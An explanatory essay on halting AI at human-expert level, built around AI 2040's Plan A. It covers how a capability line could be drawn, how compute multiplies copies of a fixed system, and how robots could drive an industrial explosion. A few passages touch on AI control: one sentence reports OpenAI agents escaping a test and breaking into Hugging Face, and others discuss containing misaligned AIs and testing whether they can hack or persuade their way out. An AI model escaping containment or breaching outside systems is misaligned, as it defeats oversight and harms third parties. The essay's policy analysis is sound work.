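# Pausing AI at human-expert level or continuing to superintelligence: what a halt would and would not prevent

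## What a halt at human-expert level means

Under a proposed halt at human-expert level, governments would let companies improve their artificial intelligence (AI) systems until the systems match the best human experts at nearly all mental work, and would then forbid further improvement. Companies could still run the systems they had, copy them and sell their services. People who propose a halt mostly want time to learn how to control more capable systems, and for laws and institutions to adjust, before anyone builds something far beyond human ability.

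A halt at human-expert level limits how capable each AI system is, but not how many run at once or what they build. Much of the argument about a halt concerns what it leaves unrestricted. A country that stopped at this level could put a million expert-level systems to work on medicine, weapons or factory design, and two million the year after. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants a halt of this kind. But he told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, in August 2026 that the world would still go through an "insane rapid transformation" if AI paused at human level.

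### Training, running and the two levels of AI

A modern AI system is a very large set of numbers. In training, developers feed the system text, code and practice problems while software adjusts the numbers, over weeks or months, until the system performs well. To run the system, its owner loads the finished numbers onto chips and gives it work, such as answering a question in ChatGPT. Each running instance is a copy, and the owner can run as many copies as the supply of chips allows. Compute, the processing power of those chips, can be used to train new systems or run old ones, and a halt restricts only the training. Kokotajlo thinks inspectors could keep the two uses separate, because a data centre with slow links between its chips can serve customers well enough but is extremely inefficient for training.

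Human-expert-level AI means AI that matches or beats top human experts at nearly all mental work but is not far beyond them. Kokotajlo and his colleagues call their version "top-expert-dominating AI". Rodriguez and Cox (2026), writing up Rodriguez's 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describe it as like humans but cheaper and faster, with a population that doubles once or twice a year.

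Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at virtually every mental task. Kokotajlo defined it slightly differently for Lawfare, as AI that is better than the best humans at everything while also being faster and cheaper. Read literally, his definition includes a system that only narrowly beats the best expert in every field, as long as it works faster and for less money. That system would also fit the description of top-expert-dominating AI. The two levels differ in how far AI surpasses the experts, but neither term specifies that margin as a number.

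Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Companies cannot yet do this reliably, which is the main reason people propose a halt. Kokotajlo puts loss of control over AI at the top of his list of dangers from building superintelligence, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, lost jobs, and terrorists with bioweapons.

### From shutdown to full speed

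The slowest course is to shut down AI development now, which would also ban AI research and might reduce the number of AI chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will lose control of it and that humans will go extinct as a result. They also think nobody can tell in advance which step will be fatal. If they are right, letting AI reach human-expert level before stopping already risks extinction.

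Halting at human-expert level means accepting that gamble in order to use the systems. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, makes the fullest case for doing so.

Supporters of pacing want AI capability to rise more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but they don't set a level at which it should stop. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has his own pacing proposal. According to Kokotajlo, about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition that summer asking that governments have the power to slow AI development and coordinate the slowdown internationally, and OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it.

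At the fast end, developers keep raising capability as quickly as money and chips allow. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats AI as a race for the United States to win and sets no limit on capability. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of *AI 2040* but is not a listed author, expects the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen to complain about any slowdown. He replies in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that his side expects much faster change with a slowdown than they expect without one.

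These positions overlap. Very slow pacing can look like a halt, and a halt with an end date is a long pause in paced development. The level at which AI stops also matters a lot. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Kokotajlo, write that freezing AI at its mid-2026 level would still produce a change on the scale of the internet over 20 years. Freezing it at expert level would produce a much larger change, because AI could by then do most paid mental work.

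### AI 2040: Plan A

Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2040*. Their group had become famous the year before for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which a race to superintelligence ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new scenario also goes year by year, but the AI Futures Project announced it as an account of what should happen, and its authors do not expect events to follow it.

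Plan A recommends the policies in its story without predicting that governments will adopt them. It does predict what would happen if they did, including the growth, the vanishing jobs and the progress on alignment. A critic can therefore accept Plan A as advice and reject it as a forecast, or the other way round. Alexander explains that the American government in the story makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it plausibly would, which includes trying to cheat.

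In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence and to let each other verify compliance. Without the deal, AI companies would have fully automated their own research in 2030, and superintelligence would have arrived the same year. Instead, the two governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capability in steps from 2030 to 2035, while companies in other countries catch up with the leaders. By 2035 AI is as good as top professionals in basically every field, and the governments halt further increases until 2040. Expert-level systems work on alignment and much else during the halt, and superintelligence is developed after it ends.

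Neither end of this timeline is firm. The year 2030 was Larsen's median guess for superintelligence in a world without a deal. Kokotajlo expects faster progress, with a median of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research. The plan lets the halt continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Alexander writes that the story starts its final climb in 2040 for narrative flow, and that if trustworthy AIs ask for time until 2100, humanity should give it to them. Kokotajlo calls Plan A a controlled scale-up through the 2030s with pauses at key points, and dislikes hearing it described as one long pause followed by a sprint.

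The authors contrast Plan A with four alternatives:

- Plan D, the default: race to superintelligence at maximum speed.
- Plan C: slow down by a few months for safety, staying inside the lead of about six months that American companies have over Chinese ones.
- Plan B: slow down, and also hold China back against its will, with strict export controls, cyber sabotage or even military strikes.
- Plan S: "shut it all down", again by a deal with China.

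Kokotajlo ranks the plans by speed, from D, the fastest, to S, the slowest, with Plan A between B and S. He admits that the list is incomplete, since the United States could, for instance, slow down alone and hope that China does the same. He also regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first and would make a deal easier to reach.

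The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Kokotajlo raised his own estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and cut his estimate for Plan D from 30 to 20 percent. Even if governments adopt Plan A, he sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

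### Where the line would fall

Halting AI at the level of top experts requires someone to judge when it has reached that level. This is hard because an AI system's abilities are very uneven. OpenAI has published new results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. In November 2026 the company published *Research acceleration*, a study of how much its coding agents, AI systems that carry out long computing tasks on their own, help its researchers. The agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79 percent of attempts at watching training runs for problems, but in 25 percent of attempts at writing the code that runs finished models for customers.

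Both kinds of work are AI engineering, so the gap exists within a single field. Success rates are also changing fast. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents' success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so these figures are not a clean measure of growing ability. They also do not compare agents with top experts. A 25 percent success rate means that the agent usually needed help, but an expert working alone might also fail at some of the same tasks.

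*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development. Yet the median researcher in OpenAI's survey would have given up 40 percent of the team to keep the agents. A system can be worth more than many of the people doing a job while still being well short of expert level on parts of it.

Uneven skills make it hard for a regulator to decide when an AI system has reached human-expert level. Suppose a top expert scores 100, and a system scores 180 in mathematics, 130 in hacking, 95 in law and 60 in planning research. Its average is 116, so a rule based on averages would require a halt. A rule based on the weakest skill would allow development to continue until planning research reached 100, by which time hacking might be at 200. A rule based on the first skill to pass 100 would have stopped this system long ago, and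 probably today's systems too, since Kokotajlo grants that Anthropic's Claude Fable may already beat the best humans at some tasks.

Existing definitions are of limited help. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute sets out a fairly exact test for artificial general intelligence. One commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. This is good enough for settling a forecast, but it sets a minimum level of capability, and a halt requires a maximum. A system could pass the test while being slightly better than a good accountant and far better than any living mathematician. It could also pass because it became cheaper to run, with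 no change in what it can do. The AI Futures Project has used a looser wording, AI at least as good as top human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks", and a reader of its blog objected that this means little until somebody defines "virtually".

The same trained system can also perform better or worse depending on how people run it. OpenAI found that two settings raised GPT-5.6's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long stretches of work so that it could continue. Neither involved retraining, so a ban on training more capable systems would not have prevented the gain. A regulator who tested GPT-5.6 before the change would have underestimated what it could do.

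The purpose of the limit may be a better guide to where it belongs than any average of abilities. Alexander gives two reasons for stopping near the level of top humans. Alignment methods that roughly work on current systems might still roughly work there. If they fail, guards, monitoring and secure data centres could still contain AIs of that ability, though not a superintelligence. Containment depends on how capable the AIs are at a few skills, above all hacking and manipulating people. This suggests separate ceilings, strict for those skills and loose for others, such as protein chemistry or tax law. Plan A partly does this by including experiments that test whether deliberately misaligned systems are good enough at hacking and persuasion to escape.

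Separate ceilings would be hard to maintain, though, because skills overlap. Most of the skill needed for hacking is skill at writing code, and OpenAI's list of mathematical advances includes cryptography, which computer security depends on. Any line two rival governments agree on will probably be a judgement that they revise as systems change. Plan A seems to accept this, since it calls for companies to publish all their training research so that outsiders can argue over who is pushing the boundary.

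### Better, faster, more numerous

Even a precisely defined halt at human-expert level would limit only one of the ways in which AI can exceed people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. It has thoughts that people would not reach with more time or greater numbers, just as chimpanzees would not reach calculus.

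A halt at human-expert level rules out what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, meaning systems vastly smarter than humans. The speed and number of systems could still grow, because both depend on chips, which companies may go on buying under a halt. Kokotajlo, explaining how expert-level systems might solve alignment, supposes a billion of them thinking at 100 times human speed. By Bostrom's definitions, that population is arguably already both a speed superintelligence and a collective superintelligence, although no member is much smarter than a very good scientist.

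How much a halt gives up and how much it prevents then depend on what AI could achieve by thinking better than human experts. Many competent people with plenty of time can solve some problems, including most of those in engineering. If nearly everything people want or fear from superintelligence is of that sort, a halt would still allow most of the benefits and most of the dangers. If the most important things require insight that no number of experts can supply, a halt would prevent much of both. Nobody has a good way to measure this in advance. Human science offers evidence for each view, since it has advanced through long periods of patient teamwork and occasionally through the insight of someone like Newton.

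Bostrom argued that the three forms of superintelligence have the same reach in the long run, because any one of them could in time develop the technology to create the other two. This complicates any halt, since a billion fast expert-level researchers could presumably work out how to build something smarter than themselves. Plan A has these researchers study how minds like theirs work and how to make smarter ones safe, and some of what they learn will also help anyone who wants to build smarter ones early.

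## How copies of a fixed system multiply

Whether a halt would really leave the world with a billion expert-level researchers comes down to a division:

number of copies = compute available for running AI ÷ compute needed per copy

If a company's chips can do 1,000 units of work a second and one copy of a system needs 10, the company can run 100 copies. With twice as many chips, or a way to run each copy on 5 units, it can run 200 copies of the same system.

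### What one copy needs

An AI system reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes how chips handle a request in two stages. They first process everything the copy has to read at once, then write the reply one token at a time. For each token they write, they must again fetch from memory the numbers that make up the system, along with stored data about the text so far. This usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so memory speed matters more than computing power during writing.

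One fetch of a model's weights from memory can serve many copies, so companies run hundreds of them on the same chips. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running the Chinese system Kimi K2.6. Total output rose with each added copy until there were about 870. Beyond that, total output stayed flat and each extra copy slowed the others.

The number of copies a set of chips can run depends on the task, because a copy that has to keep a lot of text in view needs far more compute. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens all of Nvidia's newest chips could generate per second at the end of 2025. The total was 20 billion if each copy read 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it wrote, but only 500 million if it read 128,000, as a coding agent might. At 35 tokens a second per copy, the slowest pace Epoch AI thought users would expect, that is enough for about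 570 million copies with short texts or 14 million with long ones.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, now directly measures how much power each copy needs. It replays real coding sessions on a group of chips and finds how many agents the chips can support per megawatt while staying above a minimum speed.

### Which sources of growth a halt would stop

Companies can run more AI when they buy more or better chips, and a halt on capability would not stop them from doing so. It may even free compute they already have. OpenAI uses its chips both for research and training and for serving around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. If a company spent half its compute on research and training and a halt ended all of that work, the company could run twice as many copies almost at once. Dario Amodei wrote, in an essay quoted in *Counting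 AGIs*, that the resources used to train a system could afterwards run millions of copies of it. But this gain happens only once, and Plan A would keep much of the research going.

The compute needed per copy falls when engineers find more efficient ways to run the same system. In one common method, a small system predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass, keeping those that match what it would have generated. Epoch AI estimates that this multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2. The large system's abilities don't change, so this wouldn't violate a limit on capability.

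A harder case is replacing the system with a smaller one that does equally well. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, over the past three years, as Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*. Better chips explain little of this, since chip performance per dollar has risen only 49 percent a year. Much of the rest probably comes from newly trained systems that need less computing power to perform equally well.

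A halt on all large training runs would prevent much of that fall in cost, but a halt only on higher capability would let it continue. One year of it could then add as many copies as two years of chip purchases. The trend can't go on forever, since a system can presumably shrink only so far and remain expert-level. But negotiators would have to decide whether companies may train a cheaper system that is no smarter, and that decision could change the number of copies more than any other clause in the agreement.

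### Five years of compounding

Even without cheaper systems, a growing supply of chips would allow more copies to run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

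These figures are for sales, but the number of copies depends on the total stock of chips, which grew at almost the same rate, 2.6-fold, over the latest year covered by Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Raw computing power doesn't account for memory, which often limits a running copy. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), by Jason Li of Epoch AI, describes an index that also counts memory and the links between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines Li's index with chip sales and finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Newer chips account for most of the difference from 2.6. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, and its May analysis suggests one reason is that faster memory helps only until computing power becomes the bottleneck. Over the long run, growth depends on whichever input grows more slowly. That analysis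 estimated growth for a fixed system at 3.4-fold a year.

Kokotajlo's figure of one or two doublings a year is rougher. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he bases it on how fast the world can make chips and robots. In Plan A, governments hold growth to about one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade system for compute and robots.

| Basis for the growth rate | Growth per year | Copies after a five-year halt |
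|---|---|---|
| One doubling a year (Kokotajlo's low figure and Plan A's cap) | 2-fold | 32 times as many |
| Computing power of chips sold (Epoch AI) | 2.5-fold | 98 times |
| Capacity to run a fixed system (Epoch AI) | 3.4-fold | 454 times |
| Two doublings a year (Kokotajlo's high figure) | 4-fold | 1,024 times |
| Capacity to run agents, year to mid-2026 (Li) | 4.6-fold | 2,060 times |

The bottom row is 64 times the top one, although the yearly rates differ by a factor of only 2.3. The lower rows are less likely because they need an unusually fast pace to last for five years. All five rows assume that the share of compute running expert-level copies stays the same, that each copy keeps needing the same amount of compute, and that no chips wear out.

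The assumption of steady growth is the easiest to dispute, because investors could lose interest in chips once AI stopped improving. But even if spending on chips stopped rising on the day the halt began, the stock of computing power would grow about 13-fold in five years, provided each dollar still bought 49 percent more performance every year. After a long period of 2.5-fold annual growth, chips from the latest year make up three-fifths of the stock, so even constant spending adds a great deal. If chips stopped improving too, the stock would still quadruple. Some of the early growth would already be under construction when the halt began, since a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. To hold the number of copies steady, governments would have to limit chips as well as capability, which would also deal with the compute overhang.

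The number of copies at the start would depend on how many chips were available and how many agents each chip could run. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that about 30 to 170 million agents could run at the same time on today's leading systems, or 30 to 60 million if all of them were Claude Fable 5. It calculates the number of chips from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 to 2027, because chipmakers are short of that memory. Running day and night, 30 to 170 million agents would work as many hours as at least 140 million full-time employees, and perhaps 700 million. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

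Suppose an expert-level system needed as much compute per copy as Fable 5, and a halt began with those chips in place. Doubling every year would turn 30 to 60 million copies into one to two billion within five years, and growing 2.5-fold a year would turn them into three to six billion. Kokotajlo's figure of one billion is therefore near the low end. An expert-level system might need ten times as much compute per copy as Fable 5, but at 2.5-fold annual growth that would delay these totals by only two and a half years. In Plan A the halt begins in 2035, when the world would have many more chips.

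Li and Bye warn that there could still be a glut of agents, because nobody knows whether customers will want so many. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organization tried six systems, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee. Expert-level systems would by definition meet that standard for mental work, so weak demand is a better argument about 2027 than about a halt at that level.

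### Thinking at many times human pace

A count of copies understates the workforce if each copy also thinks faster than a person. Amodei expects AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, and Kokotajlo often uses the figure of 100. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, treated 500 words a second as 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that a person thinks at ten words a second. This comparison is crude because an AI may write pages of reasoning about something that a person sees at a glance.

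By that measure, 35 tokens a second is two to three times human pace. Reaching 100 times human pace is difficult with ordinary chips. When Epoch AI compared its model with real tests, it found a fixed delay of about five milliseconds per generation step, which limits a copy to 200 steps a second even with the chips to itself. At one token per step, that is about 15 times human pace. A copy can go faster by producing several tokens per step, and *AI 2027* assumed that companies would mostly use chips designed for running AI.

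Running copies faster also takes compute that could run more of them. Once a rack is full, doubling the speed of each copy means running about half as many. A billion copies at 100 times human speed would need roughly 100 times the compute of a billion at human speed, and probably more, because fast copies share chips less efficiently. A company can use the multiples in the table for more copies or for faster ones, but can't get the full multiple in both.

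Owners would often choose faster copies over more copies, because some work consists of steps that each depend on the one before. Extra people can do little to shorten a long proof or the design of a complicated program, for example. A single copy running at 100 times human speed would do the thinking in a three-year doctorate in 11 days.

Most jobs also involve waiting. Suppose a project takes a person 100 days, with 90 spent thinking and writing and 10 waiting for results. A copy running at 100 times human speed would do the 90 days of work in less than one day but would still wait 10 days, so it would finish in about 11 days, roughly nine times as fast as the person. If half of the original 100 days were waiting, the copy would need just over 50 days, and running it even faster would save at most half a day.

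Some of that waiting comes from ordinary desktop software and is easy to remove. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a personal blog post, estimates that an agent produces code and documents at 10 to 100 times a person's rate but is no faster than a person at clicking through such software. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the best agent at the time succeeded about as often as humans did, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. Programmers, or the agents themselves, can rewrite desktop software so that an agent doesn't have to click at all. Biological experiments are harder to speed up, because cell cultures can't be made to grow 100 times faster. Fast copies could plan better experiments and, with enough laboratories, run many at once, but a five-year drug trial would still take five years.

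People are the remaining source of delay. Kokotajlo accepts that AIs thinking at 100 times human speed wouldn't bring centuries of social progress in a year, because humans would still think at their usual pace. He expects something between one year's progress and centuries' worth, since people would have fast AI assistants to talk to. During a halt, the humans who check the AIs' work would cause the same kind of delay, and removing them to save time would defeat much of the purpose of halting.

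### When many experts amount to more than one

A team of agents can produce far more than any human expert, even if no single agent can. Suppose dozens of agents translate a published 15,000-page proof into a form that software can verify line by line. At a combined 600 pages a day, they would finish in 25 days, which no human expert could do.

Translating known proofs into a form that software can check would be close to ideal work for a team of agents. People have already found the arguments, a long proof breaks into thousands of smaller statements that different agents can work on separately, and the software rejects a faulty step before anyone else relies on it. Success at this work would be weak evidence of how well a team would do jobs with no such checker.

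Having many copies can also help when a task can't be divided, as long as someone can recognise a right answer. If one attempt at a problem has a one in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one solution, and 5,000 have a more than 99 percent chance. A large enough group of experts can therefore reliably solve problems that each member would almost never solve alone, which looks from outside like greater intelligence. More attempts don't help if each one has no chance of success, as may be the case for the rare insights that separate a Newton from a competent physicist.

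For extra copies to help, their attempts also have to differ. Human experts have different teachers and make different mistakes, so a second opinion can catch errors, but copies of one system have identical training. If each copy gets one answer in ten wrong, independently of the others, a majority vote among 101 copies will almost never be wrong. If all the copies get the same tenth of the questions wrong, a vote among a million of them will still be wrong a tenth of the time. Real copies fall somewhere between these cases, because chance affects what each one writes. Plan A would have independently trained AIs check one another's work, which should help, although systems that learn from much the same text may still make some of the same mistakes.

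Coordination is the other major constraint. Fifty workers form 1,225 possible pairs and a million form about 500 billion, so any big organisation has to restrict who talks to whom. AI agents can write and read reports far faster than people can, but reading them uses compute. In Epoch AI's estimates, the same chips produced only one-fortieth as much text when each copy read 128,000 tokens rather than 8,000. If every agent has to follow what thousands of others are doing, that tracking uses most of the compute. Even if dozens of agents work well together, a million might not work well on a single problem, and they are much more likely to do so if they are split across 10,000 separate problems.

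This matters for solving alignment, the main job that Plan A gives its copies. Parts of that research suit large teams, such as running thousands of small experiments or searching a system for hidden flaws. But Kokotajlo wants years rather than months because he thinks some failures stay hidden until it is too late and researchers have no quick, reliable test for them. Without such a test, a billion copies could propose a vast number of solutions and agree on the wrong one.

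## How the same systems could build robots and factories

Copies of an AI system can design a power station, but they need human workers, and later robots, to build it or do any other physical work. Robots could then build the factories that make more robots, along with the mines, power stations and chip plants that those factories depend on, so physical output would multiply much as the copies do. Forecasters call this an industrial explosion. A halt would prevent it only if some step in the process required AI better than human experts, and most steps don't seem to.

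### Which steps need better AI

Human engineers already design robots, car plants and gas turbines, so expert-level AI could design them too. Running more copies would let a company try more designs at once. The AI could likewise plan a building site, schedule work at a mine or find out why a production line keeps stopping.

Chips are probably the hardest product for the loop to make. A chip plant works to tolerances of nanometres, in clean rooms, with machines that only a few companies know how to build. People already build and run such plants, so expert-level AI would not obviously lack the intelligence to do the same, though it would be short of equipment and time.

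Controlling the robots is the step most open to doubt. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. He assumes no superintelligence and no new technology, so his argument applies to AI halted at human-expert level. Remote work such as mechanical engineering and animation demands spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move. Robot hardware has also been good enough for a long time. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build undersea structures and perform surgery.

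The history of remote control is good evidence about the hardware but weaker evidence about the AI, because a person working a remote arm draws on a lifetime of handling things. A system could match experts at nearly all mental work without having that skill. It could presumably learn the skill, but it would need training. AFP's *Chinese robots learn from humans in tech hub Shenzhen* (2026) describes engineers trying to prepare robots for jobs using large amounts of data from cameras worn on people's heads.

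The wording of a halt could therefore determine how useful robots become. If governments banned all large training runs, robots might stay clumsy for years even if the AI directing them was as good as any engineer. If they banned only gains in general ability, companies could keep training better robot controllers, and AI-directed robots could then build more robots and factories. Drawing that line would be difficult. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, studied human-level AI combined with agile, dexterous robots and found no straightforward way to regulate the risky combinations, partly because governments also want their industries to stay competitive.

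### Robots in late 2026

Today's robots are a long way from building their own factories. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated for Epoch AI how many robots of each type the world made in 2025.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
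| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 64,000 robots in 2026. Denain and Rivière distrust that trend, because it starts from almost zero and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Most humanoids still can't do much useful work. Quadrupeds are a better guide, since customers already use them for inspection and security.

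The main obstacle to using humanoid robots is now how little work they get done, rather than their price. The Chinese company Unitree sells its child-sized G1 humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it ran day and night in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour. This requires the robot to get as much done in an hour as the worker, which current models don't.

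Robots have become more dexterous, and the best systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Tesla has chosen more elaborate hands, each with roughly 50 actuators, the devices that move the joints. Robots in warehouses and light manufacturing may not need such hands, because better software has often made up for crude hardware.

Reliability outside a controlled setting is a bigger problem. In *Physical AI*, CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, doubts that progress in AI will easily carry over to robots. A robot needs mature software, hardware and data to navigate a changing environment on its own, and according to CSET these don't yet exist at scale. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine humanoids making beds and carrying coffee in a care home, but they set the scene in 2036 and think it will stay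 fictional unless robots become safe. An industrial explosion could begin with easier work, because a factory owner can keep people out, put every part in the same place each time, and tolerate a robot that drops one part in a thousand.

Governments are pushing ahead despite these problems. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, notes that AI for robots and other machines is a priority in China's five-year plan to 2030. Ticong (2026) reports in *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040* that Japan's strategy covers 18 sectors and funds a domestic AI system to run the machines.

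### From human hands to tiny machines

*The industrial explosion*, which the research group Forethought published in 2025, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, and physical output rises tenfold within a few years.

In September 2025, Kokotajlo described to Rodriguez how AI might build robots and factories. A company hires people who know nothing about construction, and an AI watches through each worker's phone and explains where every part goes. The company also buys car factories and converts them to make robots, which use similar components. Kokotajlo assumed that a superintelligence would be in charge, and he expected the build-up to go about five times as fast as America's industrial mobilisation in the Second World War. But an AI as capable as a good site foreman could give the same instructions, and with enough copies it could guide every worker.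 A halt would remove only the extra speed from superintelligent planning.

Tenfold growth from this stage alone seems high. Workers with perfect instructions still lift and carry at human speed, and their number is limited. Wartime records can be misleading. American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, but the country did this by taking factories and workers away from other products, so it couldn't have raised all physical output in the same way.

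In Forethought's second stage, robots take over the physical work and factories run without people. Forethought estimates that robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year using today's physical technology, if AI did all the mental work.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble almost any structure that physics allows, and copy themselves much faster. One reason to expect faster replication is Wright's law, the observation that a product gets cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. If the time robots take to copy themselves shrinks in the same way, each doubling makes the next one quicker. Kokotajlo points to living things for an upper bound on replication speed, since grass can double in a few weeks and algae in a few hours. Grass is evidence that such speeds are physically possible, but engineers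 can learn little from it about how to build a machine that fast.

Better AI could make the most difference in this last stage. If a superintelligence learned ten times as much as human experts from every robot it produced, it would reach any given doubling time with a tenth as many robots, or 3.3 doublings earlier. At one doubling a year, a halt would delay nanotechnology by a little over three years. That assumes practice is enough to develop nanotechnology. If it depends on an insight that no human expert could have, a halt might prevent it for as long as the halt lasted.

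### How long a factory takes to copy itself

A rough calculation shows how a doubling time of about a year can arise. Denain and Rivière estimate that a plant the size of Tesla's in Texas could make about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. Building such a plant takes about 2,000 workers, and running it takes another 2,000 to 6,000. If each robot did one person's job, 8,000 robots could build and staff a second plant, and the first plant would make that many in six days.

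Labour at the plant is only a small part of the work, though. The second plant also needs motors, steel, machine tools and electricity, and so more suppliers, mines and power stations. Suppose it takes 250,000 robots to build and run all of that. The first plant makes them in six months. If construction then takes nine months, the second plant opens 15 months after the start:

doubling time = robots needed ÷ robots made per year + build time = 250,000 ÷ 500,000 + 0.75 = 1.25 years

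The first plant can keep making robots while the second is being built. If every plant starts another each time it has made 250,000 robots, the number of plants doubles about every ten months. Each lower row in this table changes one input.

| Case | Time to make the robots | Build time | Doubling time, one plant at a time | Doubling time, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 months | 9 months | 15 months | 10 months |
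| Construction takes two years | 6 months | 24 months | 30 months | 15 months |
| Half of the robots go to other work | 12 months | 9 months | 21 months | 16 months |

Slow construction reduces growth less when projects overlap, because a plant can be building several others at once. Sending half the robots to clean houses or build hospitals slows growth about as much as adding 15 months to every construction project.

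The figure of 250,000 robots is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. Binder instead uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from all the others, most recently published for 2017, and companion tables of the machines and buildings each industry owns. From these he calculates how fast the industries as a whole could grow if robots did all the work and owners reinvested the output. He finds that they could double in size about once a year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. Robots and chips make up so little of the total that raising their cost tenfold barely changes the doubling time. If owners reinvested only half of the output, doubling would take 20 months.

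Binder's method has a bias in each direction. It holds American production methods fixed, but companies designed those methods around human workers, and an industry built for robots should do better. It also assumes that robots can do every job. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could move to that one. This seems right for tasks that most people can learn, but retrained accountants couldn't quickly take over the maintenance of chipmaking machines.

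### Parts, power and permits

The yearly doubling applies to an industry that is already automated. Reaching that point from 16,000 humanoids a year is slower, and the first shortage would probably be of reducers. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, including six of the planetary type used in thighs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for at most 500,000 humanoids, and only if no other industry bought any. Elaborate hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs.

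Other parts are easier to supply. Existing production of servo motors would support about 4.5 million humanoids a year, and cameras, batteries and bearings are so plentiful that robots would hardly affect the market. Companies can also expand reducer production without clean rooms, because the tolerances are in micrometres. Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand took off at the end of 2027. The world could then plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. These estimates assume that humans do the engineering and management and that robots don't build robots, so production with expert-level AI might exceed them.

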